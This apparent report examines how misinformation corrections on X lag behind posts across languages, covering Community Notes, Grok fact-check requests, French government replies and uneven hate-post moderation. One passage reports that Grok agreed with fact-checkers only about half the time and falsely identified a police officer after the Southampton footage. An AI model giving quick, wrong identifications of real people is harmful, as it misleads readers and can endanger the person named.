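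*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) detected 103 languages in Community Notes and found that contributors mostly stay within one. Contributors wrote 671,358 notes between September 2024, by which time the programme was available worldwide, and June 2025, according to *Community Notes* (2025). In *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a dataset of notes that raters had judged, 57.3 per cent of the notes are in English, 10.5 per cent in Japanese and 9.9 per cent in Spanish.

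As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether X translates a note along with its post. If it doesn't, a reader in Lyon could see a Spanish claim translated into French with its correction still in Spanish. Even so, automatic translation is probably better for corrections than copying by hand, because a translated post is still the same post and can keep its note. When a bridge account writes a new post about the same event, that post doesn't carry the note unless the note concerns an image, since X can show image notes on other posts with the same picture. Researchers could settle the question in an afternoon by opening some posts with notes from accounts set to different languages.

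Some evidence suggests that corrections cross borders within English. Erdocia and Walsh cite a Maldita.es study in which The Journal, an Irish outlet, was in some periods among the fact-checkers cited most often in notes worldwide. They take this as a sign of how poorly other languages are served. Foreign users may also have been posting about Ireland and contributors may have answered them with an Irish source, in which case the system was working as it should.

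### Asking Grok

Users can also tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 requests to Grok, with its answers, from 7 March to 28 May 2025. About 18 per cent asked it to verify something and 37 per cent asked for other information. Slightly more than half were in languages other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic, so Grok serves some communities that have few note writers.

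Half the requests to Grok came more than 5.18 hours after the conversation began. Grok then took a median of 2.68 minutes to reply. Requests to verify a post came later than any other kind, at a median of 6.03 hours. Most of the delay is therefore the time before someone becomes suspicious enough to ask, which a faster chatbot wouldn't shorten.

The median answer had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies, so it mostly informs whoever asked. Posts with more Grok requests were also no more likely to get a helpful note after the researchers controlled for other traits.

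Grok's accuracy is doubtful too. Bobek and colleagues did not test it, but they cite Renault, Mosleh and Rand, who found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time. Another study they cite put the accuracy of language models at about 69 per cent. The two studies may have used claims of different difficulty, and neither measures Grok's accuracy in Polish or Tamil. In Maldita.es's World Cup test, too, about four answers in ten were wrong. Quick wrong answers about a crime can do harm, as when Grok falsely identified a police officer after the Southampton footage.

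### France's official replies

Governments can answer a foreign story themselves. After the violence of 17 October 2026, Emmanuel Macron accused Donald Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, of passing on false information about it. The French foreign ministry chose to reply directly on social media with its own figures and messages, according to *Violences du 17 octobre*, a report by the French broadcaster RTL from 22 October 2026.

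Nobody appears to have published a count of how many people saw the replies. A useful measure would compare how many views the replies and the original posts got in each language, since a reply that only French readers see does little about a rumour in the United States. Automatic translation could help the ministry, because Americans can now read a French reply in English. But X's code favours conversation, which includes replies, so an official rebuttal could spread the original post further. The ministry may have reached more people through journalists who reported on its replies than through the replies themselves.

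Earlier denials had mixed results. Japan's foreign ministry corrected the "hometown" story within four days, but the protests continued. Figures can disprove a false number of arrests or injuries, but they don't address the accusation that immigration caused the unrest.

### How far corrections run behind

The timings in Bobek and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison with the spread of a post. Let h be the number of hours in which a post gets half of all the views it will ever have, and suppose that views fade at a steady rate. The share it has gained after t hours is then

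share = 1 − 2^(−t/h).

Posts differ greatly, so the table uses two invented values of h.

| Step | Median delay | Views already gained if h = 4 | Views already gained if h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody asks Grok | 5.2 hours | 59% | 26% |
| Somebody requests a note | 7.5 hours | 73% | 35% |
| Somebody writes a note | 10 hours | 82% | 44% |
| A note becomes visible | 21 hours | 97% | 70% |

The note delays cover only posts that eventually got a note, and all four rows cover only posts that somebody asked Grok about, but the other studies give similar figures. In *Beyond the Crowd*, the first note on a health post took a median of 10.4 hours and the verdict another 7.2. Chrysidis and colleagues found that misleading videos took 9 to 11 hours to get a first note.

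Inflammatory claims spread faster than this. The Southport rumours drew an estimated 27 million impressions on X within 24 hours. At the median delay, a note would have become visible only after most of that day had passed.

The delay before a correction also starts over with each copy. If a Spanish post appears at noon and a French account retells it at three, a note on the Spanish post doesn't correct the French one, which needs its own writers and raters. Claim retrieval could shorten the delay on the French post by showing the Spanish check to a French contributor within seconds, but it can't shorten the delay on the Spanish post.

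Corrections could benefit when a post reaches foreign readers later than domestic ones. If X starts recommending a French post to Americans on its second day, a note may already be attached. But Erdocia and Walsh report that Irish fact-checkers used to see English-language claims well before their continental colleagues did, and that this gap is closing, plausibly because of AI translation. The gap used to give checkers in Germany or Spain time to prepare. This evidence comes from practitioners' observations, and nobody seems to have published the dates that would confirm it.

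### Removing hostile posts in other languages

Unlike notes and replies, moderators can remove a post or limit its reach. Platforms can translate posts into English before checking them for abuse, but this helps least in languages with little training text. Erdocia and Walsh describe how unevenly platforms fund human moderators and software across languages. One large video platform reportedly has more than 15,000 moderators for English, fewer than ten for some official EU languages and none for Irish. Leaked Facebook documents indicated that 87 per cent of the company's budget for classifying misinformation went on English. Both figures are second-hand, and the Facebook figure should be compared with the share of posts in English, not the share of native speakers. Software tuned to English can also remove harmless posts in smaller languages.

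Even threats in plain English often stay up. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026) describes 464 posts published by accounts in the United States between 10 January and 9 September. The researchers found them all with X's own search, using phrases such as "burn the mosques". Of these, 160 called for burning mosques, 110 for killing Muslims, and 194 called Muslims vermin, parasites or the like. The researchers then reported the posts to X to test both what it finds unprompted and what it removes after a complaint.

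The search found hundreds of undisguised posts that got past X in the language where moderation should be easiest. It can't show what share of such posts X catches by itself, because X could have deleted 9,000 out of 10,000 and still left the 464 that the researchers found. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Anti-Muslim Hate and Incitement Surges Online* gives a removal rate from an earlier and much smaller test, in which X removed 11 of the 30 posts the researchers reported.

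The best evidence from another language concerns an Arabic slur against Jews. CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism, reported posts containing the slur to several platforms. TikTok removed 80 per cent and Meta 59 per cent, while X removed none and limited the visibility of 15 per cent, according to JNS's *X removed none of reported posts using anti-Jewish Arabic slur*. The language was the same on every platform, so most of the difference probably came from company policy. X's record on reported posts was also poor in English.

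Flagging a post may do little to get it removed, whatever the platform. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* summarises a study for the World Jewish Congress in which platforms removed about 19 per cent of antisemitic posts that users had flagged and 18 per cent of those they had not. The study covered the whole EU, according to Israel National News' *WJC study* (2026). Regulators have pressed platforms to respond faster, with partial success. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Ofcom, the British media regulator, acknowledged that X had improved its response but remained concerned about illegal hate and terrorist content.

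None of these tests compared the same kind of post on the same platform in several languages. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess their risks, but Erdocia and Walsh note that the platforms' assessments rarely break the results down by language. Outsiders could repeat the October test with the same phrases in German, Polish and Hindi, report the posts they find and count the removals. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between removal rates of 35 and 45 per cent, they would need about 370 posts in each language, fewer than the Center for the Study of Organized Hate collected in English alone.
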